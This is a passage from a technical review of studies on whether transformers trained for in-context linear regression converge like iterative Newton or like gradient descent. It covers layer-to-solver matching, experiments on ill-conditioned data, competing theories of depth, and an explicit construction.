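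The choice of which layers to include could also change the estimated number of steps per layer. Fu and colleagues described the relation with Newton as linear from layer 3 to layer 9, and their slides summarize it as about three Newton steps per layer. There are good reasons to leave out the first two layers, which have made almost no progress, and the last three, which have nearly converged. But the researchers chose this range after seeing the heatmap, and for another solver, BFGS, they described a linear relation from layer 6 to layer 11. A gently curved relation can look straight over seven layers, though the choice of range could hardly make eightfold growth look straight.

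### Matching known solvers with each other

Fu and colleagues checked that the procedure can recover a known relation by applying it to pairs of solvers, with no transformer involved. When they matched iterative Newton with itself, the best-matching steps formed a straight line, as expected. Matching GD with Newton gave the exponential trend described earlier. They also matched Newton with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse Hessian from the changes between successive gradients. The relation became linear once BFGS had taken enough steps to form a good estimate.

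These calibration heatmaps show that taking the maximum similarity does not by itself turn an exponential relation into a linear one. They do not test the readouts, since solvers produce predictions without them. The comparison with BFGS also shows that two different algorithms can produce a straight line, since BFGS and iterative Newton update their estimates of the inverse differently.

### Other ways to count

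A simpler approach is to find the step at which a solver's squared error equals the layer's. This accounts for the size of the error, but it can pair very different methods. For example, the LSTM's error was close to that of five Newton steps. But when Fu and colleagues tested the LSTM on examples it had already seen, it did better on recent ones than on earlier ones, while five Newton steps did equally well on both. By similarity of errors, the LSTM was closest to online GD, which updates its weights using one example at a time. The LSTM scored 0.954 with online GD and 0.920 with Newton, while the transformer scored 0.806 with online GD and 0.991 with Newton.

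Hagiwara (2026, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*) trained a two-layer network with linear attention and layer normalization to reproduce the least-squares line through 50 noisy points. In the best of ten runs, the network's mean squared error was 0.000058. Four gradient descent steps with a step size of 0.5 gave 0.000061, so the two layers are equivalent to four steps when matched by error. With a step size of 0.6, four steps gave 0.002125, about 35 times the error at 0.5.

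The network in that run may not have been iterating. Layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation, and the exact formula for the slope of a least-squares line requires dividing by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara compared the reciprocals of these two quantities across 1,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.97, which suggests that the network used the normalization to evaluate the formula directly. Only two of the ten runs had a correlation above 0.9, so the explanation may not apply to the other eight. But this run shows that one can assign a number of GD steps to a network even when it probably performs none.

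Plotting the logarithm of the error against depth also measures progress, without reference to a solver. A straight line means that each layer reduces the error by the same factor, which is geometric convergence, and a line that bends downwards means superlinear convergence. Grazzi and colleagues found an almost straight line for both their transformer and Mamba on inputs with a skewed covariance, whose i-th eigenvalue was proportional to 1/i². Both networks had lower errors than GD, even though GD used the best fixed step size for each task.

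Fu and colleagues, by contrast, describe the convergence of their transformer as superlinear. The two results do not contradict each other, because they come from different data and readouts and slightly different networks. But a fast first-order method would also produce an almost constant factor per layer. Such a factor does not rule out a second-order method either, since the curve averages over directions at different stages of convergence.

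Deriving the count from the weights would avoid both the trained readout and the search for a maximum. If researchers can work out which function of S a layer applies, they can calculate how many solver steps the layer is equivalent to. So far, this has been practical mainly for small networks with simplified attention.

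## The layer-by-layer match on data with identity covariance

Fu and colleagues ran their main experiment on the task of Garg and colleagues, with up to 40 examples per prompt, noiseless labels, and inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions, whose covariance matrix Σ is the identity. They trained the 12-layer GPT-2-style network from random weights, with causal softmax attention (each position draws only on itself and earlier ones). Each layer had eight attention heads, which are separate copies of the query, key and value computation running in parallel.

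Even with identity covariance, some prompts are much harder than others. By standard estimates for Gaussian data, the condition number of S is about 9 with 5 examples, typically several thousand with 20, and about 34 with 40. The solvers therefore differ most on prompts with about 20 examples.

### How the error falls with depth

Fu and colleagues first plotted the error of each layer's prediction for prompts with more than 20 examples. From layer 3 to layer 8 the network's error fell superlinearly, so each layer removed a larger share of the remaining error than the layer before. Iterative Newton's error curve had the same shape. With fixed-step GD, each step removed a smaller share than the step before.

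On any single prompt of this length, GD converges geometrically, so in the long run each step removes a constant share of the error. The GD curve is flatter than this because it averages over prompts. GD soon removes the error on easy prompts and in steep directions, and the error that remains in the average shrinks slowly. The same averaging flattens the curves of Newton's method and the transformer, but these still bend downwards, so averaging alone doesn't explain how they differ from GD.

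The network's convergence slows after layer 8. Fu and colleagues suggest that the error is already so small by then that training does little to make the last layers carry out the algorithm precisely. The training loss supports this. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the unavoidable error with t < 20 examples is 1 − t/20, which adds up to 9.5 over the first 19 context lengths. Garg and colleagues' network had an error of 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40, so the errors from 20 examples onwards add at most about 0.4. Solving the long prompts perfectly would therefore lower the total loss by at most about 4%.

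### The matching steps

The table gives the best-matching step counts for layers 3 to 9, taken from the heatmaps. A range means the similarity is the same to three decimals throughout. The heatmaps stop at 23 steps for Newton, 40 for CG and 1,300 for GD, and the GD counts are accurate only to within about 50 steps.

| Layer | Newton, by errors | CG, by errors | Newton, by induced weights | GD, by induced weights |
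|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 100 |
| 7 | 14 | 12–18 | 14 | 200–350 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 24–34 | 15–23 | 300–1,300 |
| 9 | 20 | 37–40 | 18–23 | 1,050–1,300 |

When layers are matched to Newton's method by similarity of errors, the number of matching Newton steps rises by 18 over six layers, or three per layer on average. Matching by induced weights gives exactly three steps per layer from layer 3 to layer 7. After layer 7, the similarity of induced weights hardly changes with the number of steps, so it no longer distinguishes late iterations from one another.

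By similarity of errors, layer 7 best matches about 250 steps of GD, layer 8 matches 400 to 1,000, and layer 9 matches 900 or more. The narrow gradient-descent hypothesis, that each layer performs one plain GD step, predicts nine steps at layer 9. A badly chosen step size could inflate the GD count by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of a hundred, so the experiment rules out this hypothesis for this network.

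If Newton's method started at αI, gaining three steps per layer would multiply the GD count by eight per layer. The experiments started it at αS, so the GD count grows more slowly. With α = 1/λmax², k Newton steps recover at least half of the solution in every direction whose eigenvalue exceeds about 0.83/2^(k/2) times the largest. For t GD steps with step size 1/λmax, the threshold is about 0.69/t times the largest. Three more Newton steps lower their threshold by a factor of 2.8, so GD needs 2.8 times as many steps to match them.

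By this calculation, 14 Newton steps correspond to about 107 GD steps, and 20 Newton steps to about 850. The measured figures are 250 at layer 7 and at least 900 at layer 9, which is reasonable agreement given that a single GD step size was used for all context lengths. The number of GD steps still grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of 2.8 per layer, or about 500 over six layers. Fu and colleagues also plotted the GD steps on a logarithmic scale, where they form a straight line against the layers.

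The step counts describe the later layers poorly on long prompts. With 40 examples and κ = 34, 14 Newton steps leave less than a millionth of the error in any direction. The network of Garg and colleagues, which had the same training set-up, still had a typical relative error of about 2.4 per cent at that length after all 12 layers. If the two networks are alike in this respect, then from about layer 7 the transformer's error on long prompts is much larger than that of its best-matching Newton step. This gap barely affects similarity of errors, which mostly reflects short prompts. The straight-line match up to layer 9 is mainly a result about prompts with about 20 examples or fewer.

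### Closeness of fit does not favour Newton

The height of the peaks alone does not favor iterative Newton. At layer 7, the highest similarity of errors is 0.980 for Newton, 0.974 for GD and 0.982 for CG. CG's peak equals Newton's at layer 4 and is slightly higher at every layer from 5 to 9, but the differences are a few thousandths, too small to support a preference for either method.

Similarity of induced weights favours GD. Newton is closer to the network at layers 3, 4 and 5, although by layer 5 its lead is only 0.939 to 0.934. GD has the higher peak similarity at every layer from 6 to 12, for example 0.959 against 0.954 at layer 6. Fu and colleagues write, in the caption to a comparison that covers both measures, that transformers resemble iterative Newton the most, but their induced-weight values support this only for the early layers.

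All these maxima are also flat. At layer 7, the similarity with Newton is 0.979 at step 13, 0.980 at step 14 and 0.979 at step 15. With CG, it stays at 0.982 for seven consecutive steps. Fu and colleagues report that the straight-line distance between induced weight vectors shows the same pattern as the cosine. This would answer the objection that a cosine ignores size, but they give no figures.

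The case for a second-order rate therefore rests on the spacing of the best-matching steps, not on how close the matches are.

Fu and colleagues also plotted the similarity of induced weights against the number of in-context examples for layers 2, 3 and 12. Layer 2 resembled no solver. Layer 3 was closest to OLS when there were few examples, but soon became closest to Newton as the number grew. It resembled OLS at first because, with few examples, the positive eigenvalues of S are fairly similar, so even a single step points roughly towards the OLS solution.

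Layer 12 resembled OLS at nearly every prompt length, but its similarity to OLS dipped at around 20 examples, while its similarity to Newton's method did not. Fu and colleagues think this is probably because OLS shows more "double descent", a peak in prediction error where the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. That explanation is doubtful here because the labels have no noise, so OLS recovers w exactly from 20 examples and has no such peak, apart from rounding error.

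A simpler explanation is that the network and the Newton iteration both stop short of the exact solution. After 21 steps from αS, Newton has recovered less than half of the solution in any direction whose eigenvalue is below about 1/1,700 of the largest. At 20 examples there is usually one such direction. A network that also fails to resolve that direction will resemble unfinished Newton rather than OLS. It will also resemble unfinished GD, because GD's threshold after 1,300 steps is about 1/1,900. The dip is good evidence that the network solves the prompt approximately, leaving out the weakest directions, but it does not distinguish Newton from GD.

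### Conjugate gradient, BFGS and L-BFGS

Plain GD is a weak baseline, so comparisons with better solvers, especially CG, matter more. Fu and colleagues conclude that the transformer converges substantially faster than CG, and the results from the later layers support this. The matching number of CG steps is 1, 2, 4 and 7 at layers 3 to 6, at least 12 at layer 7 and at least 24 at layer 8. It roughly doubles with each layer, whereas it would rise by a constant amount if the transformer converged at the same rate as CG.

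The early layers provide much less evidence. By layer 6, the network has made only as much progress as seven CG steps. Almost all of that progress comes from four layers, because the first two contribute very little. Someone who saw only the first half of the network could reasonably describe it as an accelerated first-order method that takes one or two steps per layer.

Pairing each layer with the CG step of the same number tests the simplest version of that idea. Layer 7 has a similarity of 0.964 with seven CG steps, compared with 0.982 at its best match. Layer 12 has a similarity of 0.975 with 12 steps, compared with 0.994 at its best match. A cosine of 0.975 means an angle of about 13 degrees between the two lists of errors, and 0.994 means about six. One CG step per layer is therefore a clearly worse description of the late layers, though it is not far off.

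#### Why matches continue beyond 20 steps

The CG heatmap keeps changing after step 20, although its rows should be identical from there on. In exact arithmetic, CG reaches the OLS solution within 20 steps on this task, and with fewer than 20 examples it needs no more steps than there are examples. But between steps 20 and 40, the similarity with layer 9 rises from 0.989 to 0.994 and the similarity with layer 1 falls from 0.513 to 0.505, so the CG run was still moving towards OLS.

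Fu and colleagues do not explain this, but the most obvious candidate is rounding error. CG depends on each new direction being compatible with all the earlier ones, and rounding errors gradually destroy this compatibility, especially when S is badly conditioned, as it is at around 20 examples. However, the update rule printed in the paper corrects each new direction against every earlier one, which should keep the effect of rounding small. The code may have used a shorter form of the rule or an approximate search for the step length, but we can't tell which from the printed formulas.

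Whatever the cause, the counts of 24 and 37 CG steps for layers 8 and 9 are too high, because exact CG would reach the OLS solution by step 20. Ten layers that each did the work of two exact CG steps would solve every prompt completely, so the transformer's advantage over CG, the best first-order method, is at most about a factor of two in depth, compared with about a hundred over plain GD. In 200 dimensions, CG would not finish this early, so the same comparison would be a harder test of the network.

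#### What the straight line with BFGS means

BFGS (named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno) multiplies each gradient by a running estimate of the inverse Hessian. Fu and colleagues say that the linear relation between BFGS steps and transformer layers 6 to 11 is unsurprising, because BFGS also converges superlinearly on linear regression.

L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, stores only the last few changes in w and in the gradient, so its storage grows with the dimension rather than the dimension squared. If it stores fewer than 20 changes in a 20-dimensional problem, it cannot form a good estimate of the inverse curvature, and it converged more slowly than the transformer. Across these results, the transformer appears to converge about as fast as methods that keep a full estimate of the inverse curvature and faster than methods that do not.

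The division is less clear in theory. BFGS uses only gradients, never S itself. If it starts from a multiple of the identity, as it usually does, each of its estimates of w is a combination of the gradients so far. CG finds the such combination with the lowest squared error on the examples, so in exact arithmetic BFGS cannot reach a lower error than CG after the same number of steps. The two methods are known to produce identical estimates on a quadratic problem if BFGS starts from the identity and chooses each step length exactly.

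The different trends for BFGS and CG must therefore come from details such as the starting matrix, the step lengths and rounding. A straight line can arise even if BFGS doesn't need fewer steps than CG to reach a given accuracy. BFGS may be slow at first and catch up later, which would fit the line beginning only at layer 6. Because BFGS works entirely from gradients and can still produce a straight line, the result weakens the inference from such a line to a mechanism.

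The paper classifies CG in two ways. The appendix introduces it among "other higher-order methods", while the main text groups it with L-BFGS as a method that does not use full second-order information. The paper's argument depends on the second description. If CG counted as second-order, the transformer would match some second-order methods and converge faster than another, so the label "second-order" would be of little use for predicting the transformer's speed.

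### One head, more layers and noisy labels

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 12-layer network with one attention head per layer instead of eight. They concluded that the smaller network can also implement iterative Newton and that its convergence rate is closer to Newton's than to GD's. When each layer is matched to its closest Newton step, again by similarity of errors, the two networks progress quite differently.

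| Layer | Eight heads | One head |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 14 | 9 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 11 |
| 9 | 20 | 13 |
| 10 | 20–22 | 16–18 |
| 11 | 21 | 17–18 |
| 12 | 21 | 19–21 |

Both networks end up matching about 20 Newton steps. The network with eight heads gets there by layer 9 and stays there, while the one with a single head needs all 12 layers. The single-head network also progresses less evenly, at one step per layer at first and two or three in the middle. The rate of three Newton steps per layer is therefore specific to a particular trained network, and changing the number of heads is enough to alter it.

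This variation fits the broad conclusion better than the literal reading that each layer carries out a fixed number of Newton updates. If the literal reading were correct, it is not obvious why layer 4 would do one update and layer 6 would do three. A network trained to reach low error within 12 layers could easily make uneven progress across them. The common endpoint may reflect the task more than the algorithm, because after 20 steps Newton's method has solved nearly everything that affects the training loss.

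The one-head network also starts closer to GD. At layer 3, its similarity is 0.915 with a single GD step and 0.911 with a single Newton step. At layer 12, its similarity is 0.992 with Newton and 0.986 with GD, almost the same margin as in the larger network.

A deeper network with 24 layers and eight heads also converged superlinearly, similarly to iterative Newton. The shape of the curve is therefore less likely to be an accident of using 12 layers. The deeper network does not help distinguish between the candidate solvers, because extra layers add nothing once the predictions are close to OLS.

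In the last variant, Fu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the labels. The best predictor is then ridge regression, which replaces S with S + λI for a small positive λ, so they applied the Newton iteration to that matrix. The transformer again converged superlinearly. The number of Newton steps needed to match a layer grew linearly with depth, while the number of GD steps grew exponentially.

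The noise is very mild, however. The labels have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the noise is about two per cent of their size. For weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, the optimal λ is 0.01, which changes almost nothing when added to the smallest eigenvalue of S, typically above 3 with 40 examples. The experiment shows that the match does not depend on noiseless labels. It does not test much stronger noise, where a large λ would lower the condition number and reduce the advantage of a second-order method.

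### How the claim narrowed

Fu and colleagues have changed how they word their claim between versions of the paper. In the abstract for a 2023 workshop, they wrote that transformers "learn to implement higher-order optimization methods" and described the learned algorithm as very similar to iterative Newton. In a revision with the same title, they changed "implement" to "approximate". For NeurIPS 2024, they changed the title to state that transformers "achieve second-order convergence rates", which is a claim about speed, but they still wrote in the abstract that transformers learn to approximate second-order methods.

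The more cautious title fits the evidence better. The heatmaps measure how fast predictions approach OLS, which can support a claim about convergence rates fairly directly. A claim that the network implements a method is about its internal computation, which these experiments did not examine. Fu and colleagues had already conceded this point in part after the BFGS result. Because two different solvers both gave straight lines, they did not single out iterative Newton and claimed only that the network carries out, at least roughly, one of the higher-order methods.

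The results on data with identity covariance don't fully support even the weaker statement. To establish a second-order rate, one has to vary κ and ε and count the layers needed. This experiment fixed the distribution, so κ varied only with the number of examples and by chance, and the errors were too large to test the log log(1/ε) term. Fu and colleagues found that progress per layer, measured in GD steps, grows by a roughly constant factor over about six layers. A second-order method would produce this growth, but plain GD could not.

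In *NeurIPS paper reviews 2024 #10*, Julian (2025), a researcher at the quantitative-finance firm G-Research, calls the study by Fu and colleagues compelling and says that its findings challenge the widely held view that transformers mainly emulate gradient descent. Julian did not repeat the experiment, and his short review describes the network as a fine-tuned version of the one that Garg and colleagues had trained, whereas Fu and colleagues state that they trained theirs from random initial weights. The layer-by-layer measurements of Grazzi and colleagues are closer to an independent check, but they include no comparison with iterative Newton or CG, so they do not test the figure of three steps per layer.

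## Ill-conditioned problems as the sharper test

Conditioning separates the solvers more clearly than anything else. If κ rises a hundredfold, GD needs about a hundred times as many steps, while iterative Newton started from αS needs about 13 more. The identity-covariance experiments did not deliberately raise κ. Doing so should show whether a network behaves like GD or has a second-order rate, and the difference should appear at errors a trained network can reach.

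### Ten steep directions and ten flat ones

Fu and colleagues ran such a test with the same 20 dimensions and 12-layer network, but drew the inputs from a covariance Σ with ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1, so its condition number κ is 100. They drew a new random eigenbasis for every prompt, so the steep and flat directions differ from one prompt to the next.

The network still learned the task. Its error at each prompt length closely followed that of Newton's method after 21 steps, the same number of steps that matched the final layers on identity covariance. GD needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The table gives the best-matching steps for the middle layers. The heatmaps include GD only at step 1 and at every hundredth step up to 3,000.

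| Layer | Newton, by errors | GD, by errors | Newton, by induced weights | GD, by induced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| 5 | 9 | 200 | 9–10 | 200 |
| 6 | 13 | 600–800 | 14 | 500 |
| 7 | 18 | 2,300 or more | 17 | 1,400–1,800 |
| 8 | 19–21 | 2,500 or more | 20 | 2,800 or more |

The narrow gradient-descent hypothesis predicts seven steps at layer 7, so it fails here by an even wider margin than on identity covariance.

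From layer 4 to layer 7, the network makes progress equivalent to 13 Newton steps, or more than four per layer. With identity covariance, it makes progress equivalent to three steps per layer, so the rate varies with the training data as well as with the number of heads.

Newton's peaks are again not consistently higher than GD's. At layer 4, Newton's highest similarity of errors is 0.893, against 0.870 for GD, although the coarse grid may have missed GD's true peak. GD is marginally ahead at layer 6 (0.978 to 0.977) and layer 7 (0.984 to 0.982). GD also leads on similarity of induced weights at layer 6 (0.935 to 0.932) and layer 7 (0.911 to 0.905).

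Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, which applies layer matching to a nonlinear problem where the predictor is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on the examples. They compared a 12-layer transformer with five solvers, including CG and two versions of GD. Deeper layers matched later steps of all five, and in the late layers the five similarities were nearly equal. They concluded that similarity supports gradual progress towards the exact solution but does not identify the algorithm. As a control, which the linear-regression study lacks, they also trained readouts on a transformer with random weights. The similarity of its induced weights to the exact solution stayed near zero at every depth, so the readouts alone do not create the progress.

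Fu and colleagues do not report a comparison with conjugate gradient (CG), which would be the most useful one for linear regression on ill-conditioned data. They tested BFGS, where the number of matching steps rose linearly across layers 4 to 11, and L-BFGS, which converged more slowly than the network but faster than GD. In 20 dimensions, CG needs at most 20 steps regardless of κ. It can also exploit the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues of S, which with 40 examples lie roughly between 1,000 and 9,000 and between 5 and 75. The test is therefore fairly mild for CG, the best first-order method, even though it is severe for GD.

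### How much of the flat half the measures detect

Prediction error reveals little about the flat directions. They contribute only about 1 per cent of the variance in the labels (10 of 1,010 units), so a network that ignored them could still predict the labels very well. Similarity of errors also reveals little about them because, by a rough calculation, most of the squared length of an error list comes from prompts with fewer than ten examples, which are too short to determine even the steep half of the directions.

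Induced weights are more informative here, because the true weight vector has the same expected size in every direction. A network that solved the steep half perfectly and set its weights to zero in the flat half would have an average similarity of about 0.8 to a converged solver. Layer 12 has a similarity of 0.935 to late Newton steps and 0.933 to 3,000 steps of GD, compared with 0.974 and 0.978 on identity covariance, so the network recovers a good part of the flat half. The similarity also peaks more sharply than before. At layer 6 it is 0.911 at Newton step 10, 0.932 at step 14 and 0.886 at step 18, which makes the best-matching step numbers for the middle layers more trustworthy.

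The unchanged figure of 21 steps for the final layers is less reliable. Fu and colleagues explain it by the mild, logarithmic effect of conditioning on second-order methods, but even a logarithmic effect changes the number of steps needed. With 40 examples, S has a condition number of about 1,700 on these data, and Newton's method started from αS needs about 25 steps to bring the error below 0.001 in every direction, compared with 13 under identity covariance. After 21 steps on the harder data, it has recovered only about half of the solution in the weakest direction. If the final layers do match 21 steps on both kinds of data, the network leaves more of the harder problem unsolved.

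The number may be an artifact of the Newton run. Between steps 22 and 23, the run's similarity of errors to layer 12 drops from 0.986 to 0.975, and its similarity to the other late layers also drops, although a converging method should change less with each step. The most likely cause is rounding error. With fewer than 20 examples, each update doubles any error in the directions without data, and 23 doublings multiply it by about eight million, which is enough to make a single-precision calculation inaccurate. Similarity of induced weights shows no such drop, but a failure at one prompt length affects only a fortieth of that score. A layer that had reached the equivalent of 25 exact Newton steps would therefore have no good match in this heatmap.

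### Preconditioners in the weights and in the prompt

An ill-conditioned problem becomes easy for GD with the right preconditioner, a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step:

w ← w − ηP(Sw − Xᵀy).

If P is close to the inverse of S, the trough becomes nearly round. If every prompt had the same covariance Σ, training could store the inverse of Σ in the network's weights, and each layer could then take a simple gradient step without estimating curvature from the prompt. Such a network would handle κ = 100 while still using a first-order method.

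The random eigenbasis rules this out. A fixed matrix that stretches the flat directions of one prompt will stretch some steep directions of the next, and averaged over all rotations, all directions are equally steep. Fu and colleagues chose the design for this reason, and it is the experiment's main strength.

The test on ill-conditioned problems does not rule out a preconditioner that the network computes from the prompt. Fu and colleagues reply that computing the inverse of XᵀX appears to be as hard as finding the OLS solution. They cite a 2019 conjecture by Sharan, Sidford and Valiant that first-order methods cannot avoid a polynomial dependence on κ. The reply is fair for an exact inverse, but a useful preconditioner can be rough at first, and successive layers can refine it while they solve the problem. The matrix M in iterative Newton is a preconditioner of this kind.

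GD++, the rule von Oswald and colleagues used to match their deeper networks, achieves something similar by changing the inputs. Suppose the singular values of X (the square roots of the eigenvalues of S) range from 1 to 10, and a layer replaces each singular value σ by σ(1 − σ²/300). The largest falls from 10 to 6.7 and the smallest hardly changes, so κ of S falls from 100 to 45. A second such layer, rescaled to the new maximum, reduces κ to 20. Each layer divides κ by a roughly constant factor at first, so the number of layers needed grows with log κ.

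Training can find such a rule. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear-attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression as a special case. Their matrices had condition numbers of around 1,000, and the principal directions changed from prompt to prompt. The trained layers transformed the inputs in nearly the way just described. Lutz and colleagues proved that a version of the rule with fixed constants has a second-order rate, and tested the extracted solver on condition numbers from 10² to 10⁵.

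Fu and colleagues object in a footnote that preconditioned gradient descent still converges only geometrically, while the transformer converges superlinearly. Preconditioned gradient descent does have that limit if the preconditioner P is the same at every step, but it can converge superlinearly if P improves with every layer, as it does here. "Preconditioned gradient descent" and "second-order rate" can therefore describe the same network, and the κ = 100 experiment does not distinguish between them.

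### Random samples are ill-conditioned too

The earlier figure of 34 for the condition number of S, with identity covariance and 40 examples, comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. When the number of examples n and the dimension d are both large and n exceeds d, the eigenvalues of S lie between

(√n − √d)² and (√n + √d)².

With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, these limits are 3.4 and 117. With 30 examples, the condition number κ is about 98. Some prompts in the identity-covariance experiment were therefore about as badly conditioned as the covariance Fu and colleagues later chose for their hard test. Bringing κ down to 4 would take 180 examples.

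With 20 examples, the lower limit for the eigenvalues is zero, and how close the smallest one comes to zero varies randomly from prompt to prompt. The condition number κ exceeds 5,000 in about half of these prompts and 20,000 in about a quarter.

GD's average error falls slowly because of these very hard prompts. For prompts with as many examples as dimensions, the law gives an average squared error of about 0.56/√t after t well-tuned steps, where always answering zero would give an error of 1. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. After 12 steps, the error is 0.16. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer network had an error of 0.02 on prompts of this length, which GD would need about 800 steps to reach.

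GD therefore already converged slowly in the main experiment because of the samples. The κ = 100 experiment slows it further and adds a difference between directions that remains however many examples the prompt contains.

### A theory in which depth buys gradient steps

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, reach a very different picture of depth. They study deep linear attention and assume that inputs and labels occupy separate parts of the residual stream, with attention writing only to the label part. The inputs then pass through all L layers unchanged. If r lists the parts of the n labels that the network has not yet explained, each layer performs

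r ← r − (1/(Ln)) XΓXᵀr,

where Γ is a d × d matrix that the network learns in training. This is one GD step with Γ as a fixed preconditioner, so L layers perform L steps. What training decides is the content of Γ, and the answer depends on how the covariance varies between prompts.

With identity covariance, Γ becomes a multiple of the identity matrix, and the network performs L steps of plain GD with the best step size. Depth helps most when there are about as many examples as dimensions, where the samples are worst conditioned. At that point, one layer leaves half of the error, while an infinitely deep network leaves none. (The paper gives the one-layer error as (1 + n/d)⁻², but minimizing its loss formula yields (1 + n/d)⁻¹.) With unlimited examples, S becomes a multiple of the identity, and one layer is enough.

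If all prompts share one structured covariance, Γ becomes proportional to the inverse of Σ. One layer is then enough again for very long prompts, whatever κ is. This solution works only for the covariance in the training data. If the test inputs had three times the variance, for example, every layer would overshoot and double the error in the weights, so a deeper network would do worse than a shallow one.

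In the third case, the covariance rotates at random between prompts, as in the experiment of Fu and colleagues. Γ can no longer store the inverse, so training produces plain GD again, and more layers help even with unlimited examples. Bordelon and colleagues analyze this case for eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank, as they often do in natural data. In L steps, GD resolves the directions whose eigenvalues exceed roughly 1/L of the largest. The remaining error falls as L^(−β), where β measures how quickly the target variance left in the remaining directions falls as the eigenvalues shrink. With β = 1, halving the error requires twice as many layers.

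For the covariance with eigenvalues 100 and 1, this theory predicts that twelve GD steps with a well-chosen step size would solve the steep half almost completely but leave about 80 per cent of the weights in the flat half unlearned, even with unlimited examples. The squared error would still be only 0.7 per cent of the variance in the labels, so such a network might look successful on an ordinary error plot, but the failure would show in its induced weights. The similarity of 0.935 at layer 12 is hard to reconcile with this prediction.

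The two accounts differ because layers can rewrite the inputs in the networks of Lutz and colleagues, but not in the reduced model that Bordelon and colleagues solve. Without that ability, L layers can apply at most L multiplications by S. This makes a second-order rate impossible, so the reduced model cannot show that training would avoid one if the layers allowed it. Softmax does not explain the difference, since neither model uses it.

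In the theory, training doesn't even produce acceleration. Bordelon and colleagues also let each layer learn its own step size, and suitably different step sizes could let the layers carry out Chebyshev iteration. But the step sizes all start equal, and the symmetry of the loss keeps them equal throughout training. In practice, random initial weights could break that symmetry. Bordelon and colleagues did find close agreement with the theory when they trained the key, query and value matrices separately, but they started from small weights and held the label's read-in and readout fixed. Whether training discovers the transformation of the inputs may therefore depend on the starting point as well as the architecture.

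They also trained softmax networks, with and without feed-forward parts, and found that extra depth lowers the error there too. This would be expected under any of the iterative methods considered. They did not match layers to solver steps or compare the decline in error with a second-order rate, so these runs are not evidence against the measurements of Fu and colleagues.

### What a sweep over κ and depth would add

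In their conference slides, Fu and colleagues give the transformer the same step count as Newton's method, log κ + log log(1/ε). The evidence for the log κ term comes from two covariance settings, κ = 1 and κ = 100, each with a 12-layer network. Two values of κ are too few to distinguish logarithmic growth from a small power of κ, or from growth that levels off once the number of steps reaches the dimension, as it does for conjugate gradient.

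A decisive experiment would train separate networks at many depths and at values of κ from perhaps 10 to a million, and record the smallest depth that reaches a fixed accuracy. If κ rose from 100 to 10,000, a network that took three Newton steps per layer should need four or five more layers, while one that took one Chebyshev step per layer would need 381 layers instead of 38 to guarantee an error of 0.001. The results would also show how close trained networks come to the proved lower bounds on depth.

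The test data should have several hundred dimensions, so that CG could not finish early, and eigenvalues spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because CG solves problems with only two groups of eigenvalues too easily. Researchers could construct each X with chosen singular values, so that κ did not vary by chance between prompts. They would also have to measure the error in the weights separately in each direction, because errors in the flat directions barely affect the prediction error.

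Yan and colleagues' results offer a limited version of such a sweep, because the condition number in their task tends to grow with prompt length. The largest eigenvalue of the system rises, while a fixed penalty keeps the smallest from falling below a set value. Longer prompts generally needed more layers to reach the same similarity to the exact solution. However, they did not fit a law for how the number of layers grows, and a longer prompt changes more than the conditioning.

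The power-law data of Bordelon and colleagues allow a simpler test that doesn't require matching the transformer to solvers. The test is to plot error against depth on log-log axes, using prompts long enough for sampling effects to vanish. Plain GD gives a straight line with slope −β. After L layers, an accelerated first-order method resolves eigenvalues down to about 1/L² of the largest, so its line is about twice as steep. With a second-order rate, each layer lowers the smallest resolved eigenvalue by a constant factor, so the curve keeps getting steeper.

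## What a given number of layers can and cannot compute

The experiments measure how much progress one trained network makes in 12 layers, while theorems about depth concern every possible choice of weights. An explicit construction shows that a certain number of layers is enough to implement a method, and a lower bound shows that no network with fewer layers can solve the problem. Both results depend heavily on which operations the layers can perform.

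### A transformer built to run Newton's method

Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out k steps of iterative Newton in k + 8 layers. In their construction, the position of each input x holds two vectors of 20 numbers, x itself and the product Tx, where T is the 20 × 20 estimate of the inverse. No position has to store T itself, which is represented only through its products with the inputs in the prompt.

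The first three layers copy each x into a spare part of its hidden state and turn the copy into αSx. Attention can do this because S is a sum over the examples:

Sx = Σⱼ xⱼ(xⱼᵀx).

The right-hand side is an attention head with x as the query and the example inputs as keys and values. The result is T = αS, the same starting point as in the experiments.

Each of the next k layers performs one Newton step. The query is still x, but the keys and values are now the vectors Txⱼ. Since T is symmetric, the head computes

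Σⱼ Txⱼ((Txⱼ)ᵀx) = TSTx.

The layer multiplies TSTx by −½ and adds it to the Tx already in the residual stream, giving (T − ½TST)x. The feed-forward part doubles that vector to (2T − TST)x, which is the updated estimate applied to x. The last five layers multiply each Txⱼ by its label, sum the products to get the weight vector TXᵀy, copy it to the position of the new input and compute the prediction.

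The proof replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Two ReLU heads with opposite signs add up to linear attention, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The printed proof gives both heads the same value matrix, which would produce |z|, but changing one sign fixes this. The proof also uses full attention, in which every example's position can attend to all the others. The trained network's attention is causal, so the T at each position would be computed from a shorter prompt, and the sum above would no longer equal TSTx.

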